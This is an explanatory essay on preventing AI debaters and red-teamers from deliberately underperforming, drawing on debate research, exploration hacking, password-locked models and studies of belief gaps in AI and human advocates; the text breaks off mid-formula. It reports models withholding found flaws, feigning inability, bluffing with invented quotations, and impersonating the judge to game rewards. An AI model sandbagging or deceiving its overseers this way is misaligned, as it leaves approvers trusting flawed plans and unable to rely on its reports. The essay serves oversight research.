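# Preventing deliberate underperformance by AI debaters and red-teamers assigned a side they reject

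## Why adversarial oversight depends on both sides trying

Adversarial oversight methods check the work of AI systems by having someone argue against it. They suit work that is too long or difficult for a human to check directly, because the human can decide by reading an argument about the work instead. In debate, the best-known of these methods, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. In red-teaming, a person or an AI system looks for flaws in a model, plan or safety measure and reports them to whoever has to approve it.

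These methods usually rely on an assigned advocate, a person or AI system that argues a side somebody else picked, whatever it believes or prefers. The advocate may think its side is false, or it may think its side is true but not want it to win, as when an AI system has to criticise a plan it would like to see approved. In either case it could argue badly on purpose, and the judge would then wrongly conclude that the side itself was weak. AI researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Lawyers and competitive debaters also argue sides they did not pick, so courts and debate judges have had to think about what a proper effort looks like.

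### How debate works

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither discusses beaches or hotels, because each raises the point that looks most likely to defeat the other's answer. That is why a debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. Beth Barnes, a researcher who has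 worked on debate, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has a tree of claims and supporting claims in mind, the other follows one path down it looking for a flawed claim, and the judge can assess the whole tree from that path.

There is a mathematical version. Replace the judge with a simple procedure H that reads the question q and the debate and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice picks x to get a yes and Bob picks y to get a no. With best play, Alice wins exactly when

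∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some opening survives every reply Bob could make. The judge only ever sees one reply. That reply can stand in for all the others because Bob chose the most damaging one available. If Bob chose a feeble one on purpose, its failure tells the judge next to nothing about the rest. Longer debates add more layers of the same kind, and Irving and colleagues proved that with best play they can settle every problem in PSPACE (problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory), where a judge who merely checks proposed answers gets as far as NP. The proof assumes best play from both debaters throughout.

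They proposed debate mainly as a way of training models by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries many outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-reward outputs more likely. In debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models to play two roles, a solver that answered a maths problem and a critic that attacked the solution. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, since conceding brought a low reward. Such a reward penalises a debater that throws the debate, but it does not by itself rule out sandbagging, because RL can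 only reinforce arguments that the model actually tries. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses its title term for a model strategically altering what it tries in order to influence the outcome of its training.

### With and without an opponent

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one advocate argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates an expert system's answers and nobody contradicts the expert. The judges in that study answered hard questions about science fiction stories that only the advocates could read. The advocates, most of them students on New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations. Judges got 84% of the questions right after a debate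 and 74% after a consultancy. In 52% of the mistakes under consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and no opponent was there to bring it back up. Later experiments with human and AI judges, reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), also favor debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time.

Red-teaming, like consultancy, has a single advocate, but the advocate argues against the work, and often nobody defends it. A red-teamer that looks hard and finds nothing hands in the same empty report as one that never looked.

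### Why debaters do not choose their sides

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, even the same answer, and considered it an advantage that neither has to lie. In one of their experiments, however, they fixed in advance which of two programs was honest and which was the liar. The programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and a debater that learns to win will learn to be honest. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate. They also built a game for people, in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a judge who can't see it. They suggested assigning the sides in this game at random, because both players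 might otherwise prefer to tell the truth, and the game would never test how well lying works.

Random assignment also makes the results easier to interpret. Michael and colleagues used it to give the two answers even odds at the start, so that a judge had only the arguments to judge by.

The drawback is that a debater who knows the answer must argue about half the time, and sometimes more, for an answer it thinks is false. Kenton and colleagues never assigned their critic an answer, but its reward rose only when the judge rejected the solver's solution. At its best, the solver was right about three-quarters of the time, so by then the critic was mostly attacking correct solutions.

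Current models may not argue wholeheartedly for an assigned side just because someone asks them to. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement and another defend a false statement about the same piece of science. They required each copy to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned stance, because they worried that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into arguing the same position in different words.

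In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) drop assigned sides. One model proposes its own answer, and a second model decides whether to agree with it. They did this partly because consultancy looks worse than it is when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Neither model is forced to lie under this design, but the judge may hear no case against the answer, and the second model could still agree with an answer it knows to be wrong.

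### How much debate helps judges now

Recent evidence that debate helps judges is stronger for humans than for AIs. Carro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in the topics and arranged for about half of them to start from a false belief. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help them (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so their accuracy after debate was still low. Among AI judges with no belief planted in them beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

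Elasky and colleagues may explain some of that spread. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. They note that five pairings is a small sample. In the three pairings that improved, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and most of it came from catching wrong answers. The judges' rate of endorsing wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right ones barely changed.

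Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy held up after the peak with a critic but declined without one, as the solver learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer because in early trials it won almost every debate through sheer length.

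### What a judge learns from silence

A critic is useful mostly because it objects to wrong answers, which makes its silence informative too. The judge assumes that the opponent would have pointed out any serious flaw. Irving and colleagues rely on this inference explicitly in the photograph game, where each player may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so his failure to do so "is an admission that Alice is telling the truth".

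A judge can reasonably treat an opponent's silence about a flaw as evidence that there is none. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) gave a probabilistic proof that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. But the strength of this evidence depends on who is silent. Madsen and Yousefi, who modelled why people treat a failure to deny an accusation as a confession, suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between the source's motives. The judge's inference requires an opponent who would probably have found the flaw and would then have reported it, and an opponent who is sandbagging does not meet the second condition.

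A hypothetical example shows how much oversight loses when a red-teamer holds back. Suppose a red-teamer reviews 1,000 plans, of which 20% have a serious flaw. When it tries, it catches 80% of the flawed plans and never reports a flaw in a sound one. It therefore reports 160 of the 200 flawed plans and says nothing about the other 40 or the 800 sound ones. Of the 840 plans it doesn't report, 40 are flawed, so a judge who hears nothing about a plan can lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose the red-teamer withholds some of the flaws it finds.

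| Share of found flaws withheld | Flaws reported | Flawed plans among those passed in silence | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 of 840 | 5% |
| Half | 80 | 120 of 920 | 13% |
| All | 0 | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

In the last row, the review was worthless because the judge is back at the starting figure. A judge who assumes full effort will believe the 5% in every row, and so will approve three times as many flawed plans as expected in the second case and five times as many in the third. The example also understates the risk, because it assumes the red-teamer withholds a random half of the flaws. A red-teamer with a preference about the outcome would more likely report the flaws it didn't care about and still look diligent.

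In general, if p is the share of plans with a flaw, d the chance that the critic finds a flaw that is there, and s the share of found flaws it withholds, then

P(flaw | silence) = p[1 − d(1 − s)] / [1 − pd(1 − s)].

This formula depends on skill and honesty only through the product d(1 − s), so a critic that finds 80% of flaws and withholds half of what it finds produces the same figures as an honest critic that finds 40%.

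In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, so they briefly had a critic that withheld objections. At the start of training, it often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly flawed maths.

Most debate studies assume that both debaters are trying. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) openly assumes that both "will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate", and leaves out of scope the possibility that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes effort an explicit condition, arguing that debate training can cap the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned "as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during ...".

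It is hard to tell from a transcript whether both sides tried, because advocates who are trying also leave arguments unanswered. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 46% of the judges' mistakes involved a debater with the correct answer who missed an important argument or piece of evidence. These debaters were competing for places on a leaderboard, so they presumably didn't see it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes another cause, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that even an opponent who is trying cannot efficiently refute. In both cases the transcript lacks an objection, as it would if the debater had thought of one and withheld it.

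## What counts as deliberate underperformance

A debater that leaves out an objection is sandbagging only if it kept the objection back so that the other side would win. An advocate underperforms deliberately when three things are true together:

- Shortfall: there was a better case for its side than the one it made.
- Ability: it could have made that better case with the knowledge, time and space it had.
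- Aim: it made the worse case because it wanted a worse result for its side.

A better case here means a better argument within the rules, which is not always the argument most likely to win. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic learned to bluff. It often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge often believed it. A critic that won't bluff may win less often, but its refusal doesn't deprive the judge of anything useful.

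### Removing one condition at a time

An advocate that wants to lose, or has been told to, is not sandbagging if it still argues as well as it can. Kenton and colleagues, for example, told their solver to give wrong final answers. Early in training it obeyed, sometimes revealing this with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly.

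An advocate that lacks the ability to argue better is just weak. This can be hard to recognise, because an advocate may know the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge, even when it argues as well as it can. In a separate experiment, the same researchers rewarded their critic using the true answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its feedback too noisy.

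People often perform below their ability without aiming to. A debater who gets tired in the last round, for example, could have done better but didn't want to lose.

*Propensities Please* (2026) applies all three conditions to data analysis. The researchers gave models 20 ordinary questions and a scenario in which a board worries that models are secretly sabotaging research. The board believes that a model able to get an analysis exactly right could also skew one unnoticed, so a high score looks incriminating. The researchers counted a question as sandbagged only if the model got it wrong, the same model had answered it correctly in a plain version of the test, and an AI judge that read the model's reasoning concluded that it had submitted the wrong answer on purpose. This strict standard will probably miss sandbagging by models that don't write down their intentions.

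For those models, the overseer has to infer the aim from behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a definition that makes this possible. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob could get the money without a fire, he wouldn't light one, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

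Suppose a debater leaves out its best argument and loses. We can test whether it intended to lose by asking if it would still have left the argument out had it known that the judge would rule against it whatever it said. If it was only saving effort, it would have, so it didn't intend to lose. If it was trying to lose, it would have had no reason to leave the argument out. The definition also covers outcomes sought only as a means to something else. A red-teamer that holds back so that a plan will go ahead intends to lose the argument, even if it doesn't care about losing as such.

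An overseer could test an AI system for deliberate underperformance by telling it that the verdict is already fixed and seeing whether it then makes the argument it had left out. The test works only if the system believes the overseer. Ward and colleagues prove that intentions can be inferred from behaviour only for an agent that adapts optimally to such changes, and current models may not adapt that well.

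### When an advocate "could have" done better

Ability needs a test of its own, since nobody can observe the argument an advocate didn't make. *Exploration Hacking* has a formal definition, written for RL, that makes "could have" precise. For each prompt x, let T\*(x) be the set of outputs that the kind of model the developers are hoping for would readily produce. In a debate, these might be the arguments that expose the real flaw in an opponent's answer. A model is exploration hacking if it almost never produces anything in T\*(x) on some non-negligible part of its training prompts, although it has the latent capability to do so. Either of two findings establishes the capability:

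- Similar prompt: on a prompt x′ that means nearly the same as x, the model produces outputs in T\*(x′) with a probability well above zero.
- Nearby model: a slightly altered copy, whose parameters θ′ satisfy ‖θ − θ′‖ < δ, produces outputs in T\*(x) with a probability well above zero on all the prompts where the original fails.

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) has a simple example of the similar-prompt test. Researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, whether it could draw various things using text characters. It said it could draw a cute puppy with its tongue sticking out, but when asked for a "demonic half-starved zombie puppy", it denied being able to draw at all, though it clearly could. Across the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects they tried, the model claimed it could draw only the pleasant one about three-quarters of the time, and never the reverse.

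The definition doesn't specify how similar the prompts must be or how small δ is, and the researchers describe both tests as possible heuristics that others might improve. A reworded prompt can also give the model new help. If a critic misses an error and then finds it when asked to look closely at step three, the new prompt has helped by telling it where to look. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, guarded against this when they built models that performed well only after seeing a password. The password could not contain any information about how to solve the task. It also had to raise the score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more.

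The nearby-model test has a similar weakness, because a small change to a model can teach it something new. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration sometimes improved models that had not been hiding anything. A nearby model's success may therefore show only that the skill was easy to add.

The formal definition also leaves out intent, although the informal one includes the word "strategically". A model that fails on one prompt because of an odd phrase but succeeds on a paraphrase would pass the similar-prompt test for latent capability without having tried to fail. On multiple-choice questions, a low enough score can show both that a model has the ability and that it is failing on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical tests for faked symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 two-choice questions will get about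 50 right, so someone who gets only 30 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Open-ended argument has no chance level, so the method could at most apply to a critic's yes-or-no verdicts.

### Hidden ability and unacquired ability

In the cases so far, the advocate could have made a better argument during the debate but didn't. In Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris call this "hiding their latent capabilities". They distinguish it from "not living up to their potential", where the model deliberately avoided learning to make the argument.

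One example of a hidden ability comes from red-teaming. A model must show how an AI could carry out a catastrophic sabotage, which would require many separate copies to follow the same plan without communicating. The model may be able to think of a plan that it could follow consistently, but choose not to follow it.

A model can avoid acquiring an ability by experimenting too little during training. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to attack a certain kind of argument, and the model hasn't learned which works best. If it picks one arbitrarily and uses it every time, training will produce no evidence about whether another would have worked better. After training, the model really is a mediocre critic. It fails the ability condition in any particular debate, since it couldn't have done better. The deliberate underperformance happened during training, when the model learned less than it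 could have in order to stay weak.

A model that hides an ability can still use it against its developers, unlike one that never acquired it. But an unacquired ability is harder to demonstrate, because rewording the prompt can't bring out a skill the model lacks. Further training might produce the skill, but that would look much like ordinary learning. Redwood Research distinguishes the problem from an ordinary lack of capability because it is caused by the model's misalignment, but allows that the usual methods for making models more capable may still work on it.

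### Hard cases

A critic that concedes a point it can't win is not sandbagging, because it has no better case to make. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, so conceding to a correct solution was following the instruction. Conceding to a solution it knows is wrong would be sandbagging, even in the same words, so counting concessions can't distinguish the two. With training, the reward for winning overrode the instruction, and the critic began nitpicking the wording of problems. A critic that never concedes may be trying hard to win without trying to find real errors.

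An open refusal to argue for a falsehood usually isn't sandbagging either. The advocate could have argued, and its side may well lose because it didn't. But if it refuses because it doesn't want to assert something false, it would refuse even if its side were certain to lose anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it didn't intend the loss. An advocate that refuses in order to make its side lose does meet all three conditions, but the overseer can at least see the refusal and find another advocate.

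Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but it should not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. The document also gives Claude less reason to refuse, because it does not count a persuasive essay written on request as a lie. It treats such an essay as a "performative assertion", which both parties know is not a statement of the writer's own views. The same should apply to a debate in which the judge knows that the debaters did not choose their sides.

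A refusal disguised as inability is much more worrying. In another anecdote from *Won't vs. Can't*, a researcher asked an early version of Claude that could operate a computer to find photos of the researcher online. It replied that it couldn't access the internet. When asked to click on Firefox, it clicked on the text editor next to it, although it had clicked on Firefox correctly almost every other time. The model fell short at something it was able to do, but Anthropic makes no strong claim about why its models do this, so the aim remains unproven.

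A debater may make a sound but bland case that leaves out its strongest argument. Everything it says is true, and the judge has no particular reason to be suspicious. This is sandbagging if the debater knew the argument was stronger, had room for it, and left it out in order to lose. It is not sandbagging if the debater misjudged which argument was strongest, or if it is generally cautious and would have been just as bland on the side it preferred. This may be the hardest case to prove, since the overseer has to establish both what the debater knew and whether it meant to lose.

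A red-teamer is plainly sandbagging if it reports ten trivial flaws but knowingly withholds a grave one so that the plan will pass. It has reported 10 of 11 flaws, or 91%. But if the grave flaw would do a hundred times as much damage as each trivial one, the reported flaws account for only 10 of 110 units of damage, or 9%. The long list makes the omission worse, because the approver will take it as evidence of a thorough search and be more confident that the plan has no serious flaws.

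A model that does badly because it was trained to, and not to serve a goal of its own, is not sandbagging in the sense used here. Taylor and colleagues' password models are an example. Their developers trained them to do badly unless a password was present. The models still had the ability, as their performance with the password showed, but they had no further goal that doing badly would serve. The researchers call them an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. They add that developers might produce similar models by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. If someone trained a model this way to fool an evaluator, that person would be deliberately deceiving the evaluator, but the model would still not be sandbagging.

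Finally, a debater may risk a bold argument and lose. Ward and colleagues discuss a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving surgery and no chance without it. The patient dies, but the robot didn't intend the death, since it would not have been equally willing to withhold surgery and let the patient die. Likewise, the debater should not be judged to have intended the loss. If the bold argument had a 55% chance of persuading the judge and the safe one 40%, the debater made the right choice at the time, so there was no shortfall. If the bold argument had only a 10% chance, there was a shortfall, but it was sandbagging only if the debater knew the odds and chose the argument because of them.

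### Whether an overseer should care about motive

An overseer who only wants reliable verdicts could reasonably ignore motive. The judge can't distinguish a critic that withholds flaws at random from a less skilled one, and in both cases the overseer should trust the critic's silence less and try to get better criticism. Taylor and colleagues distinguish removing underperformance from detecting sandbagging. Removal only has to bring out the model's full ability, whatever was suppressing it, while detection also has to avoid flagging models that aren't sandbagging. In a 2026 post on debate, Brown, Kirch and colleagues treat exploration hacking as one undesired behaviour among others and study how RL removes such behaviours, without starting from an agent that is scheming about its training. The legal test for ineffective counsel also does not depend on why a lawyer performed badly.

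An overseer needs to know how the critic will perform next time, and motive affects that. An honest critic's error rate on a fair sample of test cases is a reasonable guide to its error rate on similar real ones. A critic with an aim of its own may fail only where failing serves that aim. Suppose 200 plans each have a serious flaw, and a critic that can find 80% of such flaws wants 10 of the plans to go ahead. It reviews the other 190 honestly and reports 152 flaws. Its overall rate is 76%, close to the 80% it would have managed by trying throughout, but it has reported none of the flaws in the 10 plans it favored, where an honest critic would have caught about eight.

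Motive also affects whether a remedy lasts. Redwood Research distinguishes between a model's general decision to sandbag and its decision to sandbag on a particular type of input. Training on good demonstrations might change the general decision, or it might only teach the model to stop sandbagging on inputs that resemble the demonstrations. A model that is weak because of a bad habit has no reason to distinguish those inputs from others. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from their password models than from models that sandbag to serve their own goals.

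The second answer is stronger for anyone who relies on a critic repeatedly, but it gives an overseer reason to care about only part of what people usually mean by motive. The overseer should care much more about which cases the critic wants to lose, and whether it would behave differently under test, than about whether its reasons are good. *Exploration Hacking* has a category for "safety-motivated sandbagging", in which a model knowingly gives wrong answers to avoid revealing something harmful. A red-teamer might likewise withhold a flaw because describing it would help an attacker. The approver would still pass a flawed plan, and would have been far better off if the red-teamer had said openly that it was withholding something.

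## How much disbelief alone weakens an argument

An advocate may argue badly for a claim just because it thinks the claim is false, without wanting to lose. It may think of fewer arguments or put them less convincingly. The innocent belief gap is how much worse an advocate does on a side it disbelieves than on a side it believes, when it tries equally hard on both. The larger this gap is, the more an overseer should expect weak cases from honest advocates, and the less a weak case suggests sandbagging.

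### AI debaters on both sides of a question

Most debate experiments can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of being wrong, because they use questions with a known answer, and the debater who defends the wrong answer usually disbelieves it too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using questions with no agreed answer. It tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

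The researchers started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction, and has to decide whether to keep working on it. They asked each model for a clear stance five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any of the four models changed its stance, which left 145. The remaining views were stable, at least in that a model nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

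Every pair of models then debated every question, and each model defended both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The prompt said that winning was the primary objective and didn't allow conceding. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

The researchers ran the debates in two formats. In simultaneous debates, both models wrote each round without seeing what the other was writing, and the judge read every exchange twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. In sequential debates, the second debater could answer what the first had just said. If speaking order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing, but it won far more in all pairings except one. The simultaneous debates are therefore the better evidence.

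To compare the models, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If the ratings are E₁ and E₂, then

P(player 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings mean even chances. A player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and one who is 200 points ahead 76%. The overall ratings were:

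| Model | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

The formula fits the results fairly well. In simultaneous debates, o3 was 199 points ahead of Gemini. With that lead, the formula predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates, and it won 80%.

The researchers then rated each model as two separate players, one arguing the model's own view and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued their own view. The same happened in consultancy, where there was no opponent.

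The drop varied between models. In the sequential debates, o3 and Gemini lost relatively little by arguing against their own views, while GPT-4o lost much more. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly as persuasive as o3 when each argued its own view, yet its overall rating was 102 points lower. If a model's overall rating is roughly the average of its ratings for the two sides, Claude must have been about 200 points worse than o3 at arguing against its own view. An overseer therefore can't apply the gap measured on one model to another, even if the two are equally good at defending what they believe.

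### Better arguments that lost more often

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments. In each pair, the same model had argued for and against its own view on the same question. They didn't tell GPT-5 which was which, and asked it which argument was clearer, which contributed more to understanding the topic, which had better evidence, and which was less aggressive towards the opponent.

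For all four models, GPT-5 more often judged the argument against the model's own view to be clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and examples. They were slightly more aggressive. In one set of comparisons, GPT-5 picked them as the less aggressive of the pair 46% of the time.

The models were less persuasive when they argued against their own views, but apparently wrote better arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from human psychology. Lying takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for better ones. They admit that it's unclear whether this applies to AI systems. A simpler possibility is that the models were defending the harder side. In one scenario, a debater arguing that a personal trainer should lie about certifications can't rely on the reader's sympathy and has to supply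 reasons.

The two measurements also cover different things. A verdict depends on the arguments and on how acceptable the judge already found the conclusion. GPT-5 was supposed to ignore the conclusion when it rated clarity and evidence. Suppose arguing an unpopular side lowers a debater's rating by 216 Elo points, and its better arguments raise it by 40. The debater is still 176 points behind and will win only about 27% of its debates, even though it argues better than its opponent.

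### How much of the gap comes from the judge

In the simultaneous debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same stance on a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which debater defended it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own beliefs probably played a substantial role, so the figure of 216 points is not arbitrary.

This is a serious problem for measuring the belief gap. Comparing models with each other is fair because every model defended both sides, but comparing a model's arguments for its own view with its arguments for the opposite view is not, since it may be much easier to persuade this judge of one side than the other.

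Suppose belief had no effect at all on how well the models argued. Suppose also that the judge had a favourite stance on every question and chose it 84.5% of the time, and that on nine questions out of ten this was also the view of both debaters. The debater arguing its own view would then win

0.9 × 84.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 77.6%

of the debates, which is equivalent to a lead of 216 Elo points. The ratings would show a large belief gap although there was none.

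The nine-in-ten figure is made up, but some overlap is likely. The judge came from the same company as one of the debaters, and the four models seem to have had similar priorities. For example, when obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, they consistently chose the law.

I don't think the judge's preferences fully explain the gaps. If they did, models with similar views should have had similar gaps, but GPT-4o's was much larger than o3's.

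 But it isn't possible to say from these results how large the gap would be with a neutral judge.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe their measure of belief as relatively weak, because a model that keeps giving the same answer may only have learned that people want that answer. In the sequential debates, the prompts described a judge whose outlook clashed with a debater's beliefs, but the real judge had instructions to be objective. Debaters may therefore have tailored their arguments to the wrong kind of judge. Nobody checked whether the models were trying, either. The prompt told them to win, and the quality of their arguments suggests that they didn't give up, but the measured gap could in principle include some sandbagging.

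### People come to believe the side they argue

A further complication with human advocates is that their disbelief tends to fade once they have a side to defend. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied this at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions. The organisers assigned sides at random, and teams had 15 minutes to prepare.

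Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual claims, which would help one side, were true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, they asked whether more than 35% of British respondents to a survey thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good. They also asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the *other* debates on the same motion, which measures debaters' faith in the side rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of a cash prize.

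Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group leaned towards its own side, and they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on which side would win debates elsewhere. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. How debaters divided money between charities barely changed. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gaps were still 5.1 and 7.9 points. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts, but just as much on who would win.

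Law students show a similar effect. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 of them acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in randomly assigned roles. Afterwards, 50% of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who argued against it and 40% of those who played a judge. The whole exercise took most students 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them that they were now giving a neutral opinion made no detectable difference.

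*Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) had already found the same bias in moot court competitions at four American law schools, where students argue an invented appeal. After the contests, students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been given. According to Spamann, sides were assigned effectively at random at three of the four schools, and the typical student had spent more than 30 hours on the case.

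These shifts are limited. A gap of seven points on a scale of 100 leaves most of a debater's original opinion intact, and Spamann points out that a 30-point difference in predictions is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. Still, an overseer who wants to know whether an advocate disbelieved its side should ask before assigning it, because the role will influence any later answer. If the overseer has to ask afterwards, it may help to have the advocate list the weaknesses of its case first. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried this with 468 law students and found that it reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would decide, but not in their opinions about what settlement was fair.

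Carro and colleagues measured their models' beliefs only before the debates, so their results don't show whether AI debaters persuade themselves in the same way.

### Whether belief makes people argue better

The debating competitions also provide a fairly clean test of the belief gap's own effect. Experienced adjudicators score each speaker, and sides are assigned at random, so whether a side suits a debater's existing beliefs is down to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues could therefore compare the same debater's scores in rounds where the side suited those beliefs more or less well.

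Belief helped very little, if at all. When a debater's initial factual beliefs were one standard deviation more favourable to the assigned side, the speaker score was 0.028 higher, with a standard error of 0.017. That is tiny whether the unit is a point on the adjudicators' 60-to-100 scale or a standard deviation of the scores. Even if it is a standard deviation, which would make the effect larger, a debater's chance of outscoring an equally good opponent would rise only from 50% to about 51%. The researchers regard the result as only indicative.

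This may understate the gap. Beliefs about a few related facts only roughly indicate whether someone accepts the motion, and a rough measure makes a real effect look smaller. The adjudicators also try to write balanced motions, so few debaters would have had to defend something they found absurd. The debaters had also practised arguing for arbitrary sides for years, and a model without that practice may have more difficulty doing so.

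The moot court results even point the other way. Eigen and Listokin found that overconfident students did worse, as judged by their legal writing instructors. *Attorneys Beware* (Baratz, 2013), a law student's summary of the study, says that the students with the highest opinion of their case did significantly worse than those who thought it was close. An advocate who sees the other side's strengths may be better prepared to answer them. But confidence, unlike the side, was not randomly assigned. Weaker students may have been worse at noticing the problems with their case, so lack of skill could have made them both confident and unpersuasive.

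The competition data are better evidence about cause and effect. They suggest that skilled people who want to win can argue a side they doubt almost as well as one they believe, at least when the sides are evenly matched.

### What an overseer can infer from a weak case

Losing on a disbelieved side is weak evidence of sandbagging, and it is easy to overrate. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a debater is throwing debates on sides it rejects, and that a debater doing so would lose 95% of them. Let L be the share that an honest debater would lose on those sides. After n losses in a row on unrelated questions,

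odds of sandbagging = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.95 / L)ⁿ.

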